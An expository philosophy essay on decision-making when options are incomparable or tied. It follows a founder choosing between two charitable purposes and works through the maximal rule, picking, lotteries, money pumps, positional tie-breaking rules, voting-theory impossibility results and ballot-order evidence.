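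In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath rejects the maximal rule using the case of Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp. A guard tells her that only one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. Neither choice is better than the other, so both are maximal, and the rule implies that she can justifiably choose either child. Jitendranath thinks this is plainly wrong, because if any choice is hard, in the sense that no option is rationally justified, Sophie's is.

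He also gives a formal argument. He claims that if a list of options does not present a hard choice, and choosing between a new option and any option selected from the list would not be hard either, then adding the new option cannot make the choice hard. If we also accept the maximal rule, a list of one or two options never presents a hard choice, because at least one option is maximal. By adding options one at a time, we can extend this result to every finite list. So anyone who believes in hard choices must give up either the principle about adding options or the maximal rule, and Jitendranath gives up the rule.

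The proof is valid, but it adds little to the example. A finite list with no cycles always has a maximal option, so the rule implies that the choice isn't hard even without the principle. The case against the rule therefore rests on the claim that some choices have no justified option, which its defenders deny. They can agree that Sophie's situation is terrible and that she will grieve whichever child she saves, but they deny that she does wrong by saving one.

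Jitendranath also answers the story of the donkey. He says that once the donkey considers the danger of starving, it has a reason to rank the haystacks as equals, and then either is best. This seems mistaken, because the danger of starving shows that each haystack is better than nothing, but not how the two compare with each other. If it made them equal, adding one wisp of hay to either would be enough to decide between them.

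He is more persuasive when further inquiry is possible. He describes a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who cannot rank prescribing an unproven mixture of drugs, with possibly fatal side effects, against withholding it. It would be reckless to treat the two as equal just because neither is known to be worse. The founder can accept this point and keep the maximal rule if she adds waiting to her list of options. If waiting for more evidence is better than signing either charter now, both rules permit only waiting. If signing either charter is better than waiting, the maximal rule permits H and K, while the best-only rule permits nothing, not even waiting, and so cannot be a reason for caution.

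The maximal rule therefore seems better for selecting a goal, so long as the list includes every real alternative to choosing now. Chang would not accept it without qualification, because it treats parity and incomparability alike. She thinks either choice is rational if H and K are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

### The same permissions for different reasons

The founder can know that both purposes are permissible without knowing why. Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by the properties that matter in each context and a relation that weighs sets of these properties against one another. Together these determine which options are permissible, but different combinations can permit the same options. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism largely agree about what people should do, and he compared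 their proponents to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List compare such agreement between moral theories with W. V. Quine's point that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations.

In one theory in the founder's table, for example, K is incomparable with H and with H+, and any maximal candidate is permitted. In another, K *ties* with each of them, in a loose sense that allows H+ to be better than H, and a candidate is permitted if it beats or ties with each rival. The two theories permit the same candidates in every row of the right-hand column. Dietrich and List show that permissions based on incomparability can always be recast as permissions based on ties of this loose kind.

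Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. James Dreier thinks little is at stake between theories that always permit the same actions, while Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about reasons should care which explanation is right. The founder also has a practical interest in the question, because her trustees will one day have to decide whether loneliness counts as hardship, and they may look to her reasons when the wording of the charter doesn't settle it.

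Two theories can agree about one list of purposes and disagree about another. Suppose one theory permits any purpose that scores at least 2 on both criteria, while another permits any purpose unless a rival scores higher on both. Both theories permit H, which scores 10 and 2, and K, which scores 4 and 9. If we add a purpose that scores 3 and 8, the first theory permits it because it meets the threshold, but the second forbids it because K scores higher on both criteria. The permitted set {H, K} isn't enough to predict this disagreement.

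Looking at more contexts can also help distinguish an exact tie from incomparability, as the small-improvement argument does. In a choice between H+ and K, only H+ is permissible if H and K are tied, whereas the maximal rule may permit both if H and K are incomparable. But even a complete record of permissions sometimes doesn't distinguish a tie from incomparability. In Brown's satisficing theory, two outcomes with the same total well-being can be called either equally good or incommensurable without changing what is permissible in any situation.

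### What remains when several goals are permissible

Suppose the founder has settled on a theory, checked her list, and found that R(C) is {H, K}. The theory can't guide her choice between them, since applying it again returns the same set and choosing H complies with it as well as choosing K. She needs a further step to select one, whether by picking, by lot, by position in a list or by a weighted score.

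The theory may still restrict how she takes that step. Sen points out that preferences can depend on the process of choosing and on who chooses. The founder may be free to adopt H but not for a bribe, or she may owe two rival groups of supporters an equal chance. If so, "adopt H by a fair draw" and "adopt H for a bribe" are different options, and R can permit one without the other.

What the theory permits can also depend on her earlier choices. The maximal rule, applied to each choice separately, permits both steps of Chang's normative leakage, from H+ to K and then from K to H. Dietrich and List allow a context to include past events, so a theory could forbid H to someone who has already given up H+ while permitting it to someone choosing between H and K for the first time.

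Someone who dislikes arbitrary choices might look for a moral theory that leaves fewer of them. If two outcomes are equally ideal, their goodness gives no reason to choose one over the other, so the choice between them has to be arbitrary. A theory that rarely produces such ties therefore seems to have an advantage.

Whether finer distinctions are an advantage depends on where they come from. Dietrich and List describe a theory that tells a planner to satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible. Suppose two distributions each satisfy eight people out of ten, but the remaining two fall short by one unit each in the first and by five each in the second. Dietrich and List suggest adding a rule that prefers the smaller total shortfall. This makes the theory more discriminating, and the rule has a justification, because anyone who cares whether people get what they are entitled to has reason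 to care how far they fall short.

A theory that permits only the purpose whose name comes first in the alphabet never leaves a tie between differently named purposes, but it is worthless as a guide to what matters. Adding alphabetical order to a better theory as a tie-breaker would not remove the arbitrariness, because somebody has to choose that tie-breaker. It would also create an error. "Advance knowledge" comes before "relieve hardship", so the enlarged theory would make it *wrong* to devote the trust to relieving hardship, only because of how that purpose is spelled.

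Having fewer ties is therefore a merit only when the distinctions that remove them have some support. An unsupported tie-breaker may still help the founder get the charter signed, but she should treat it as a way of choosing between permissible purposes, not as evidence that the purpose she rejected was impermissible.

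## Picking and drawing lots

The founder has two permitted purposes and no reason to prefer either. Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational agent in that position can act at all. The eleventh-century Persian theologian Al-Ghazali imagined a hungry man who sees two equally tempting dates and can take only one. The man will surely take one, so Al-Ghazali concluded that choosing must involve a quality whose nature is to tell two similar things apart. The better-known European version is Buridan's ass, the donkey in Sen's argument, which faces bales of hay instead of dates. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan.

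*Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) collects answers from philosophers who denied that such cases arise. Descartes thought that a person who feels indifferent because nothing pushes her either way has only the lowest grade of freedom, and he took her indifference as a sign that she lacks knowledge. Leibniz held that a prevailing reason always moves the will, even if only through perceptions too small to notice. If Leibniz is right, the founder will have a reason for whatever she signs, though she may never find out what it is.

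### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the modern account in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). In their sense, a person chooses when her preferences determine which option she takes, and picks when her preferences are symmetrical and she takes one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit later illustrated the conditions for picking in *Opting*, where someone holds out a bowl of candies that you believe are identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none.

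That last preference is what saves the donkey. The argument, applied to two options A and B, runs:

1. The agent has a reason to take A or B rather than neither.
2. She can act on that reason only by taking A or by taking B.
3. Nothing favours A over B, or B over A.
4. So she has a reason to take one of them, and no reason to hold back from either.

Someone who takes one of several identical candies can have a good reason to take a candy without having, or needing, a reason to take that particular one. Leibniz wrote that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and on this account he was right, because choosing requires a reason to prefer one option. A hungry man offered two equally good dates therefore can't choose between them, but he can still pick one. Buridan's donkey, standing between two equal piles of hay, starves only if it refuses to eat until it has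 a reason to prefer one pile.

Situations like this can arise even when the options aren't perfect duplicates. Pettigrew explains in *Normal Rationality* that they are common because the differences people know about are often irrelevant to value, and people don't know about many of the others. Champagne adds that more information may not end them. An experimenter could tell a shopper the weights of two soup cans to any number of decimal places, and the shopper might stop caring.

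Theorists disagree about how a person manages to pick. Champagne treats picking as a distinct power, much as Al-Ghazali did. He criticises the social theorist Jon Elster for suggesting that some neutral feature, such as one option catching the eye, explains why a person takes it. Champagne thinks that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing, but this seems wrong, because a cause need not be a reason. Sunlight on the left-hand bale may explain why the donkey went left without making that bale any better. In *The Concept of Picking* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone takes the simpler view that when reasons don't settle the matter, an agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to them. If Stone is right, the founder needs no special faculty to pick a purpose.

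The founder's case still differs from the bowl of candies, because her two purposes are very different and, if they are incomparable, she isn't indifferent between them. Champagne's view that it makes no difference whether options are identical or merely equal in utility may be true of ties, but incomparable options can't be equal in utility. This doesn't affect the argument above, because its third step requires only that nothing favours A over B. The founder can also say more for her pick than the candy-eater can. If she signs the charter for H, she can point to all the reasons for relieving hardship, though she can't claim that they outweigh the reasons for advancing knowledge.

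Nicholas Rescher argued in *Choice without Preference* (1959–60) that an agent in this position should select at random, because a method that favours one option treats the options as unequal when their known claims are equal. The agent then has a good reason for her method, though not for the result. Tossing a coin is one way to carry out what Pettigrew calls a "second-order decision", a decision about how to decide. Another is to follow a fixed order, such as always taking the left-hand can. Rescher's argument shows why random selection is reasonable, but not why favouring one option would be wrong. A shopper who always passes over the same can of soup does it no injustice. Random selection is better than just picking only if something else is at stake.

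### Hunches, desires and delegates

A founder who says "I just picked H" may actually have had a hunch that H was better, one she couldn't explain but that may have reflected years of watching charities succeed and fail. Or she may have felt a brute desire for H. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone separates picking from both of these, and also from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. He also argues that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification. To justify choosing H, the founder must show why it was the better purpose, while to justify picking it, she must show that she had run out of reasons and still needed to act.

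Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways of proceeding without decisive reasons: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. He holds that each may be appropriate in different circumstances. The founder could pick in a second, which is enough if nobody else has an interest in the result. Randomising takes a little more trouble, but other people can check it. She might defer to the future trustees if they will have to live with the decision, or to someone who knows the field better than she does.

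Judging makes sense only if the founder's hunches tend to be right. A doctor who has seen a thousand patients learns whether her hunches were right by seeing who recovers. The founder will write one permanent charter and may die before anyone knows how it turned out. She has had no chance to train her judgement on decisions of this kind, so a feeling that H is right may reflect only what is familiar to her.

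These methods also differ in whether they bear on the theory that permitted both purposes. If she has a reliable hunch that H is better, she has some evidence for H, and it was too early to say that nothing favoured either purpose. A coin toss carries no information about merit, so it would be a mistake to read heads as a sign that hardship matters more.

### What a lottery adds

When a person picks, something causes her to take one option, and she may not know what. Suppose the founder's closest friends are scientists and she signs the charter for K. She may believe that she picked, even though a wish to please her friends decided her choice. A fair draw removes that possibility, since neither her friendships nor a bribe can affect how the coin lands. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone calls this the sanitizing effect of lotteries.

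A lottery keeps out good reasons as well as bad ones, so it is dangerous if she uses it too soon. If she could learn with a week's work that K would become pointless within twenty years, a coin toss today would still give K a 50% chance of being chosen. The case for a draw is therefore strongest when she has considered every good reason she can find and still has cause to fear bad ones.

A lottery can also be fair to people. If one group of donors has campaigned for H and another for K, and their claims on the founder's attention are equally strong, she can't satisfy both, but she can give each an equal chance. Picking would not do this, even if she had no bias, because the losing group could never know what chance it had. She owes this fairness to the donors, not to the purposes, because a purpose such as knowledge isn't wronged by being passed over. This argument for a lottery therefore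 doesn't apply when there are no rival claimants, as may be the case when Kate, the young woman from Schmidtz's example, decides between surgery and another career.

Even where there are claimants, whether they have equal chances depends on how the slips are assigned. If H and K get one slip each, the supporters of each have a chance of one half. If the supporters of H submit a second draft that differs only in wording, and the founder adds a slip for it, their chance rises to two thirds. She can avoid this by drawing first between the two groups and then, if necessary, between drafts. But she has to decide who the claimants are before she draws, and she can't use the draw to decide this.

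She must also accept the result. If she tosses a second time when K wins the first toss, the chance of H rises from one half to three quarters. The donors who supported K would then have good reason to complain, even if each toss was fair.

### Travellers lost in a forest

Descartes had a low opinion of indifference, but he gave advice about acting in ignorance in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He says that travellers lost in a forest should walk as straight as they can in one direction, rather than wander about or, worse, stay where they are. They should not change direction for slight reasons, even if they first chose it only by chance. They may not reach the place they wanted, but they will probably end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest.

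This advice depends more on walking straight than on how the travellers choose a direction. If they choose one at random and keep to it for sixteen miles, they finish sixteen miles from where they began. If they instead choose a new random direction after every mile, they typically finish only about four miles away, because the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of one-mile stretches.

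The founder's trust could waste its effort in much the same way if each new board drew lots between hospitals and laboratories and abandoned whatever the last one had half built. The comparison is limited, though. Any edge of the forest will do for the travellers, so they only need to keep walking straight. The trust's two purposes would produce quite different results, and sticking to a bad purpose would not make it worth pursuing.

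Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, took up the story in a 1913 essay, *The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive*. Descartes had meant the rule for practical life and expected reason to reach certainty in theory. Neurath replied that scientists also have to act before they know enough to decide. In both cases, once people have considered everything they know, they need an "auxiliary motive", something unrelated to the merits of the options, to let them act. Drawing lots is the plainest example.

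Neurath thought that modern people disliked drawing lots because they wanted to believe their insight could settle everything. He called that belief pseudorationalism and said it leads to self-deception and hypocrisy. Someone who can't decide between H and K may persuade herself that a feeble argument for H is strong. If she draws lots instead, she admits where her knowledge stops. Neurath regarded this admission as an achievement of reason, which nearly reverses Leibniz's position. Any whim would get Descartes's travellers walking, but if they draw lots, nobody will later mistake their choice for an insight.

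### From soup cans to a life's aim

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser take their standard examples of picking from supermarket shelves, but settling a life's aim in the same way need not be frivolous. When Ullmann-Margalit calls picking a matter of "small" decisions, she means that the reasons are evenly balanced, not that little depends on the result. Someone in a burning building who sees two identical doors and has no idea which leads out should pick one at once, even though her life depends on it.

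High stakes do make it worse to pick too early. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, counts ease and simplicity among the advantages of picking, and a shopper may reasonably take the nearest can even when a closer look would have shown that another was better. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains that the less we care about the gap between a satisfactory toothpaste and the best one, the more reason we have to stop at the first satisfactory one. The gap between two final ends may be enormous, so the founder should not pick just to avoid the effort of thinking.

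*Opting* raises a harder problem. Ullmann-Margalit uses the term for big personal decisions with four features: the decision changes the person's central beliefs and values, it is irrevocable, she knows both of these things when she makes it, and the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in her life afterwards. People usually forget a soup they didn't pick, but a mathematician who could have been a concert pianist may go on measuring her success against the career she gave up.

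On the usual account, a rational person does what best satisfies her present desires, given her present beliefs. Someone who opts will come to value things differently, and she can't tell beforehand how. She therefore has to judge two future lives by standards she expects to lose in either. Pettigrew asks whether she should appeal to her current values or her later ones. Her later values may not help, since a surgeon will probably be glad she became a surgeon and a musician glad she became a musician. Two careers can seem unranked for this reason alone, whereas the donkey will like hay just as much whichever bale it eats.

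Neither a coin toss nor more ordinary deliberation solves this problem. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that people find opting so hard that they disguise it from themselves. Some drift into a career or a marriage by small steps and see only in retrospect that they made a big decision. Others arrange their thoughts until one option looks inevitable, as it does to a religious convert. Openly drawing lots avoids both kinds of self-deception, but the mathematician would have to live with knowing that only a coin kept her from the piano, and she might find that harder to bear than having chosen for a poor reason.

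Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she recommends dividing the big step into several reversible ones when possible. Someone offered a professorship in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide. Kate could work in a hospital before she applies to medical school. This is better than tossing a coin at the outset because she may find a reason to choose one option along the way.

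The founder's decision isn't strictly a case of opting, because Ullmann-Margalit excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, and writing a charter may hardly change the founder's values. But the charter is as permanent as an opting decision, and it will shape the trustees who spend their careers carrying it out. She therefore has more reason than a shopper to test both purposes on a small scale first and, if she draws lots, to record that the draw settled the matter. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), Ullmann-Margalit argues that rational choice theory makes no choice difficult in principle, since someone who aims to maximise a value faces at worst a difficult calculation. The founder's choice is difficult because she has no single value to maximise, and more deliberation won't supply one once she has looked as hard as the stakes deserve.

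### A coin toss at every offer

Someone who draws lots once only has to accept the result, but she runs into trouble if she draws again whenever a new choice comes up. Suppose H- is H without one useful clause, which makes it slightly worse than H, and K is incomparable with both. An adviser first asks the founder to select H or K, and she tosses a fair coin. If she selects H, the matter is closed. If she selects K, the adviser then lets her keep it or exchange it for H-, and she tosses the coin again.

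| First toss | Second toss | She ends with | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | none | H | 1/2 |
| K | K | K | 1/4 |
| K | H- | H- | 1/4 |

She ends with H- a quarter of the time, although she could have had H. This is the normative leakage that Chang described.

If H and K were tied, tossing a coin would do no harm, because a founder who held K would refuse H- without tossing. She would end with H half the time and K half the time. Repeated tossing is therefore safe for tied options such as soup cans but risky for incomparable goals, although in both cases the person may say she has no preference.

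Eric Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows more generally that systematically randomising between noncomparable options can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money, which economists call a money pump. A decision maker can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. If she is indifferent between the options, randomising costs no more than deliberate selection. The result applies to someone who randomises as a policy and meets a suitable series of choices, so it does not count against a single draw. It also assumes that she prefers more money to less, which provides a clear measure of loss even when nobody can compare the options themselves.

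Adding money to the founder's case shows how large the loss might become. Suppose she holds the charter for H and has $100. The adviser offers to exchange H for K for a one-dollar fee, then K for H for another dollar, and so on. A dollar is far too little to settle which purpose is better, so she tosses a coin at every offer. After forty offers she will on average have accepted twenty and lost $20, and about half the time she will hold H again, with less money. The fee never gives her a reason to stop, because each exchange takes only one more dollar. But if the adviser could only make H worse while leaving K alone, the loss would have a limit, because H would eventually become so bad that K was plainly better and she would refuse to exchange K for it.

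*Rational choice*, an essay on means and ends, provides a test for such policies. It defines a person's choices as rational if they can never lead her through a sequence of decisions to an outcome she would not have chosen from the full set of options. The test is lenient enough to allow someone to prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. The founder who tosses a coin at every offer still fails it, because her policy can lead to H-, which she would never take if H were available. The essay's point is that we can criticise her without appealing to outside standards, since she can see by her own standards that something has gone wrong.

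If she looks ahead, she can avoid the loss by taking H at the start, since she knows that if she selects K, a later coin toss may lead her to trade it for H-. But then she has rejected K because of her habit of tossing coins, which has nothing to do with whether knowledge is a worthy purpose. *Money-Pump Arguments* also warns that foresight blocks only the standard version of the pump, and that other versions work against agents who look ahead.

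### Holding to the first selection

A simpler remedy is for the founder to toss a coin once between H and K, and afterwards give up what she has only for something better. If the coin selects K, she keeps K when the adviser offers H-. She ends with H half the time and K half the time, and never with H-. Her purposes remain incomparable, and K still had an equal chance at the start.

The rule also works for longer sequences, provided that "better" is transitive, meaning that anything better than an improvement on K is also better than K. Suppose she refuses a purpose y while holding h, and ends with f. She only exchanges a purpose for a better one, so f is either h or better than h. If y were better than f, it would also be better than h, and she would have accepted it. So she can't end with a purpose worse than one she refused or, by the same reasoning, worse than the one that lost the first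 toss.

The coin therefore did not cause the loss, since she would risk the same loss by following a fresh whim at each offer, and she is safe if she lets a coin decide once and then keeps to the result. A looser rule, under which she refuses only what is worse than something she has already passed up, would also protect her here. It would rule out H- but still let her exchange K for H or H+. But she would then have to remember every purpose she ever gave up. Under the stricter rule she only needs to know her current purpose, which is an advantage for a trust whose trustees change every few years.

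If the founder keeps K year after year and refuses both H and H+, an observer might wrongly conclude that she thinks K is better than either. Her refusals show only that she is following her policy. They are not evidence about how knowledge compares with hardship, and she should not come to treat them as evidence herself. Pettigrew reports a similar point from Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, who saw that a shopper who always takes the left-hand can doesn't thereby show that she prefers it.

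A critic may ask why the founder should follow her policy when the adviser returns with H-, since she can no longer have H and nothing favours K over H-. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that attempts to escape money pumps by being resolute (sticking to an earlier plan) run into problems once spelled out. The most familiar problem is that a resolute agent may have to carry out a step that she now thinks is worse than the alternative. The founder never has to do this, because K is not worse than H-. The maximal rule therefore permits her to keep K, and her policy only settles a choice that the rule leaves open. The policy works even if having selected K gives her no new reason to favour it.

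## Rules that decide by position

A founder who means to keep her first selection still has to make it, and she may not want to leave it to a coin. She could take whichever permitted purpose comes first on her list. This is a positional rule, meaning one that selects a candidate by its place in an order and not by its merits. (Voting theorists also use "positional" for methods that award points for each place on a voter's ballot, which are something else.)

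People often use such rules. An employer with two equally good applicants may hire the one who applied first, or the one she interviewed last. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, mentions chess tournaments that use alphabetical order when every other tie-breaker has failed. Trustees who can't rank a proposed purpose against the existing one usually keep the existing one. That rule doesn't help the founder, who has no existing purpose to keep, but her successors may need it.

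Unlike picking, a rule that decides by position gives a result that other people can check. If the founder just picks H, nobody can tell whether she did it properly, because there was no procedure to follow. If she takes the first purpose on a dated list, anyone with the list can repeat the selection fifty years later and get the same answer. A coin toss can't be checked this way, since a second toss may come up differently. But the founder has to fix both the list and the rule in advance. If she chooses between "first" and "last" after seeing the list, she is still just picking a purpose.

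### Choosing from a list

Economists usually model an agent as choosing from a set, which has no order. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) have the agent choose from a list instead, a finite sequence in which no candidate appears twice. A choice function D picks one member of every list, and its pick may change when the same candidates appear in another order. They then consider two conditions that a sensible choice function might meet.

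*Partition independence* says that the founder can cut a list in two, choose from each part, and then choose between the two winners, without changing the result. If L₁ and L₂ are the two parts,

D(L₁ followed by L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

*List independence of irrelevant alternatives* says that removing a candidate she did not choose leaves her choice as it was.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that the two conditions are equivalent. To prove one direction, suppose that removing losers never matters and that x wins on the whole list. Split the list in two. If we remove everything outside x's part, x still wins. If we remove everything except x and the winner of the other part, x also wins. So choosing a winner from each part and then choosing between those two winners gives x, the same result as choosing from the whole list.

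Their main result describes every choice function that meets these conditions. The agent must choose as if she had a complete ranking, with ties allowed, and had labeled each class of tied candidates "first" or "last". She finds the best class on the list and takes its first or last member, according to the label.

For example, suppose H₁, H₂ and H₃ are three drafts of the hardship purpose that differ only in wording and are equally good. A fourth draft, H-, lacks a useful clause and is worse than the other three. The list is H-, H₂, H₃, H₁, and the founder cuts it in the middle.

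| She chooses from | Label "first" | Label "last" |
|---|---|---|
| the whole list | H₂ | H₁ |
| H-, H₂ | H₂ | H₂ |
| H₃, H₁ | H₃ | H₁ |
| the two winners | H₂ | H₁ |

The top and bottom rows agree under either label, and H- never wins, although it heads the list. Position matters only between equals.

No other way of breaking ties by position works. Suppose the founder takes the *second* of the tied drafts, which is H₃. A supporter of H₁ could win by getting H₂, a losing draft, withdrawn, because H₁ would then be the second tied draft.

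The theorem also covers the agents Herbert Simon described, who take the first satisfactory option they meet, or the last option on the list if none is satisfactory. Such an agent sorts options into just two classes, satisfactory ones labelled "first" and unsatisfactory ones labelled "last". Her rule is consistent, though it ignores differences in merit within each class.

### Lists of incomparable purposes

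The founder's ranking does not fit this model because it is incomplete. H+ is better than H, but K is unranked against both. Suppose she strikes out every candidate that is worse than another on the list, then takes the first that remains. From the list H, K, H+, she strikes out H and takes K.

Now suppose she divides the work. One committee gets H alone and returns it. A second committee gets K and H+, can't rank them, and returns K because it comes first. The founder then chooses between H and K, can't rank them either, and takes H. She ends up with a purpose that the maximal rule forbids, since H+ was on the original list. Each committee followed the rule, but the second discarded the only candidate that could have eliminated H.

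The founder can't fix this with a cleverer rule of the same kind. By Rubinstein and Salant's theorem, a rule that satisfies partition independence and lets position decide between H and K must treat them as tied. If it also selects H+ over H in either order, it must select H+ over K in either order too. Ties behave this way in the small-improvement argument, but the founder denied that her two purposes do. If she insists on partition independence, she has to act on a complete ranking that she doesn't believe in.

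It would be better for each committee to send the founder *all* its unbeaten candidates, in their original order. The founder would then receive H, K and H+, strike out H, and take K as before, using position only for this last choice. This works for any finite list as long as "better" is transitive, because any beaten candidate is also beaten by some unbeaten one, which always reaches the final list.

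When candidates arrive one at a time, the founder's choice of positional rule matters a great deal. Suppose an adviser offers H, then K, then H-. If she takes the latest offer unless it is worse than what she holds, she moves from H to K and then to H-. She ends with H- every time, whereas repeated coin tosses led there only a quarter of the time. If she keeps what she has unless something better arrives, she stays with H.

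### Why no rule can treat everything alike

"Take the first" favours a purpose for a reason unrelated to its merits. A fairer rule would still always name exactly one winner, but it would treat the candidates alike, so that renaming them only renames the winner. It would also treat the criteria alike, so that it makes no difference which criterion supplies which ranking.

No such rule exists for two candidates and two criteria. The result is a standard one in the theory of voting, where voters take the place of criteria, and Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives a proof of a few lines. Applied to the founder's case, it runs:

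1. Breadth ranks H above K, and durability ranks K above H. Suppose the rule selects H.
2. Swap the names of the candidates. Now breadth ranks K above H, and durability ranks H above K. A rule that treats candidates alike must select K.
3. Return to the original case and swap the criteria instead. Again breadth ranks K above H, and durability ranks H above K. A rule that treats criteria alike must still select H.
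4. Steps 2 and 3 lead to the same situation, in which the rule would have to select K and also H. That is impossible.

If the rule selects K at the start, the same argument works with the letters exchanged.

The proof assumes that the rule uses only the rankings. The founder also has scores, 10 and 2 for H and 4 and 9 for K. These are not symmetrical, because swapping the candidates gives H the scores 4 and 9, while swapping the criteria gives it 2 and 10. A rule that added the scores would select K by 13 to 12 and would arguably treat everything alike. But adding the scores assumes that a point of breadth is worth exactly as much as a point of durability, and so far she has no grounds for that.

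She could also look for a third criterion. With three criteria and two candidates, she can choose whichever candidate most of the criteria favour. But if she adds a third candidate, one criterion may rank them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each candidate then comes first once, second once and last once, so a symmetric rule cannot choose among them.

The economist Hervé Moulin found the general condition. With m candidates and n criteria, a rule with all three properties exists if and only if m can't be written as a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *Anonymous and neutral majority rules* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) traces this condition to a problem in Moulin's 1983 book.

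| Candidates (m) | Criteria (n) | Divisors of n above 1 | m as a sum of them | Does a rule exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | none | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2 + 3 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | none | yes |

The bottom row suggests that the founder, who has two criteria, could have a symmetric and definite rule if she added a third purpose, but that rule might have to select the worst one. Suppose she adds P, the trust for counting the pebbles on one beach, which comes last on both criteria. Swapping H with K and also swapping the two criteria leaves the problem unchanged. A symmetric rule that selects H must therefore also select K, and vice versa, so a rule that is also definite has to select P.

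This is typical of the symmetric rules that survive in such cases. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) cites a result by Campbell and Kelly for all cases where m is greater than the smallest prime divisor of n. A rule with all three properties must then select a candidate from the bottom half of every ranking. Moulin also has a stricter condition that excludes such rules. A rule with all three properties that never selects a candidate every criterion ranks below the same rival exists only when n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m. For two criteria, that condition always fails, however many candidates the founder adds.

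So she has to give up equal treatment of the candidates, equal treatment of the criteria, or a definite winner. A positional rule treats the candidates unequally, since H wins when it heads the list and would lose if K did. She could instead treat the candidates equally and the criteria unequally, but with only two criteria, one would have to decide every disagreement. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) makes the corresponding point that with two voters, the only possible voting rules are dictatorships. She would then need a reason to put breadth before durability, or durability before breadth. A lottery treats both the candidates and the criteria equally, but it doesn't determine a winner in advance because it gives each purpose a chance of one half.

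Feys proves a more general version, which covers sports leagues as well as elections. If the available information leaves two contestants interchangeable, a rule that treats them alike can't rank one above the other. Whoever runs the contest must leave the tie unbroken or use what Feys calls "arbitrary external data", such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. Coin flips and alphabetical order differ in how easily someone with an interest in the result can control them.

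### Who writes the list

If the founder has promised to take the first purpose on the list, the secretary who types the list makes the decision. People can also manipulate alphabetical order. It puts "Advance knowledge" first, but a supporter of H could win by retitling H "Abolish hardship". Keeping whatever purpose is already in place favours whoever acted first.

Order can also influence a decision when nobody has adopted a positional rule. The best evidence comes from elections. Until 1975, most statewide ballots in California listed the incumbent first. The state's Supreme Court then struck down both that practice and alphabetical ballots, and the legislature replaced them with a lottery. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the name at the top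 moves to the bottom.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this procedure to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in districts that listed the candidate first with the share elsewhere. They needed many races because each election has only one random draw, so in a single race the rotation may happen to match some other difference between districts. An earlier study had reported that George W. Bush did more than nine percentage points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in Republican voter registration, which the ballot couldn't have affected because registration came before the election.

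| Average gain from first place, in percentage points | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Nonpartisan candidates | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The figures for the two major parties in general elections are indistinguishable from zero. Those in primaries are small, but Ho and Imai estimate that a different candidate order might have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of the primaries they examined. They attribute the pattern to the effort of reading about each candidate. A voter who knows little and has no party label to go by is more likely to stop at an early name that seems acceptable.

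A later paper, *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), studied 29,076 local contests in California from 1995 to 2021, where ballots carry no party labels. It also found that being listed first helped candidates in general. First position raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points, and a white man's by just under two and a half. So the size of the advantage from an arbitrary order may depend on who is listed first.

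The founder will think about H and K for longer than most voters think about a candidate for state controller, and the results for general elections suggest that order matters less to people who already know what they want. Order is more likely to affect her earlier, when she decides which purposes to examine closely. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven papers, numbered arbitrarily, and time to read only three. Of these students, 79% chose paper 1, 14% chose paper 5, and 39% chose exactly the first three. This was a small survey about an imaginary task, but a founder with seven possible purposes and time to investigate three could easily drop the fifth without a reason.

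She can't correct for this by favouring the end of the list instead. Rubinstein and Salant cite studies of figure skating, the Eurovision Song Contest and a competition for violinists and pianists, in which the last few performers had the advantage because judges tended to give higher marks as the event went on.

### Shuffling the list first

If the founder shuffles the list so that every order is equally likely and then takes the first purpose, she is holding a lottery in which each of the m candidates has a 1/m chance of being chosen. Rubinstein and Salant describe the general case, in which a fixed rule applied to a randomly ordered list gives each candidate a probability of selection.

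These probabilities depend on the rule as well as the shuffle. In the earlier example with four drafts, if she takes the first draft whatever it is, each has a one-quarter chance of being chosen, including the inferior H-. If she takes the first of the *best* drafts, H- has no chance and the other three have a one-third chance each.

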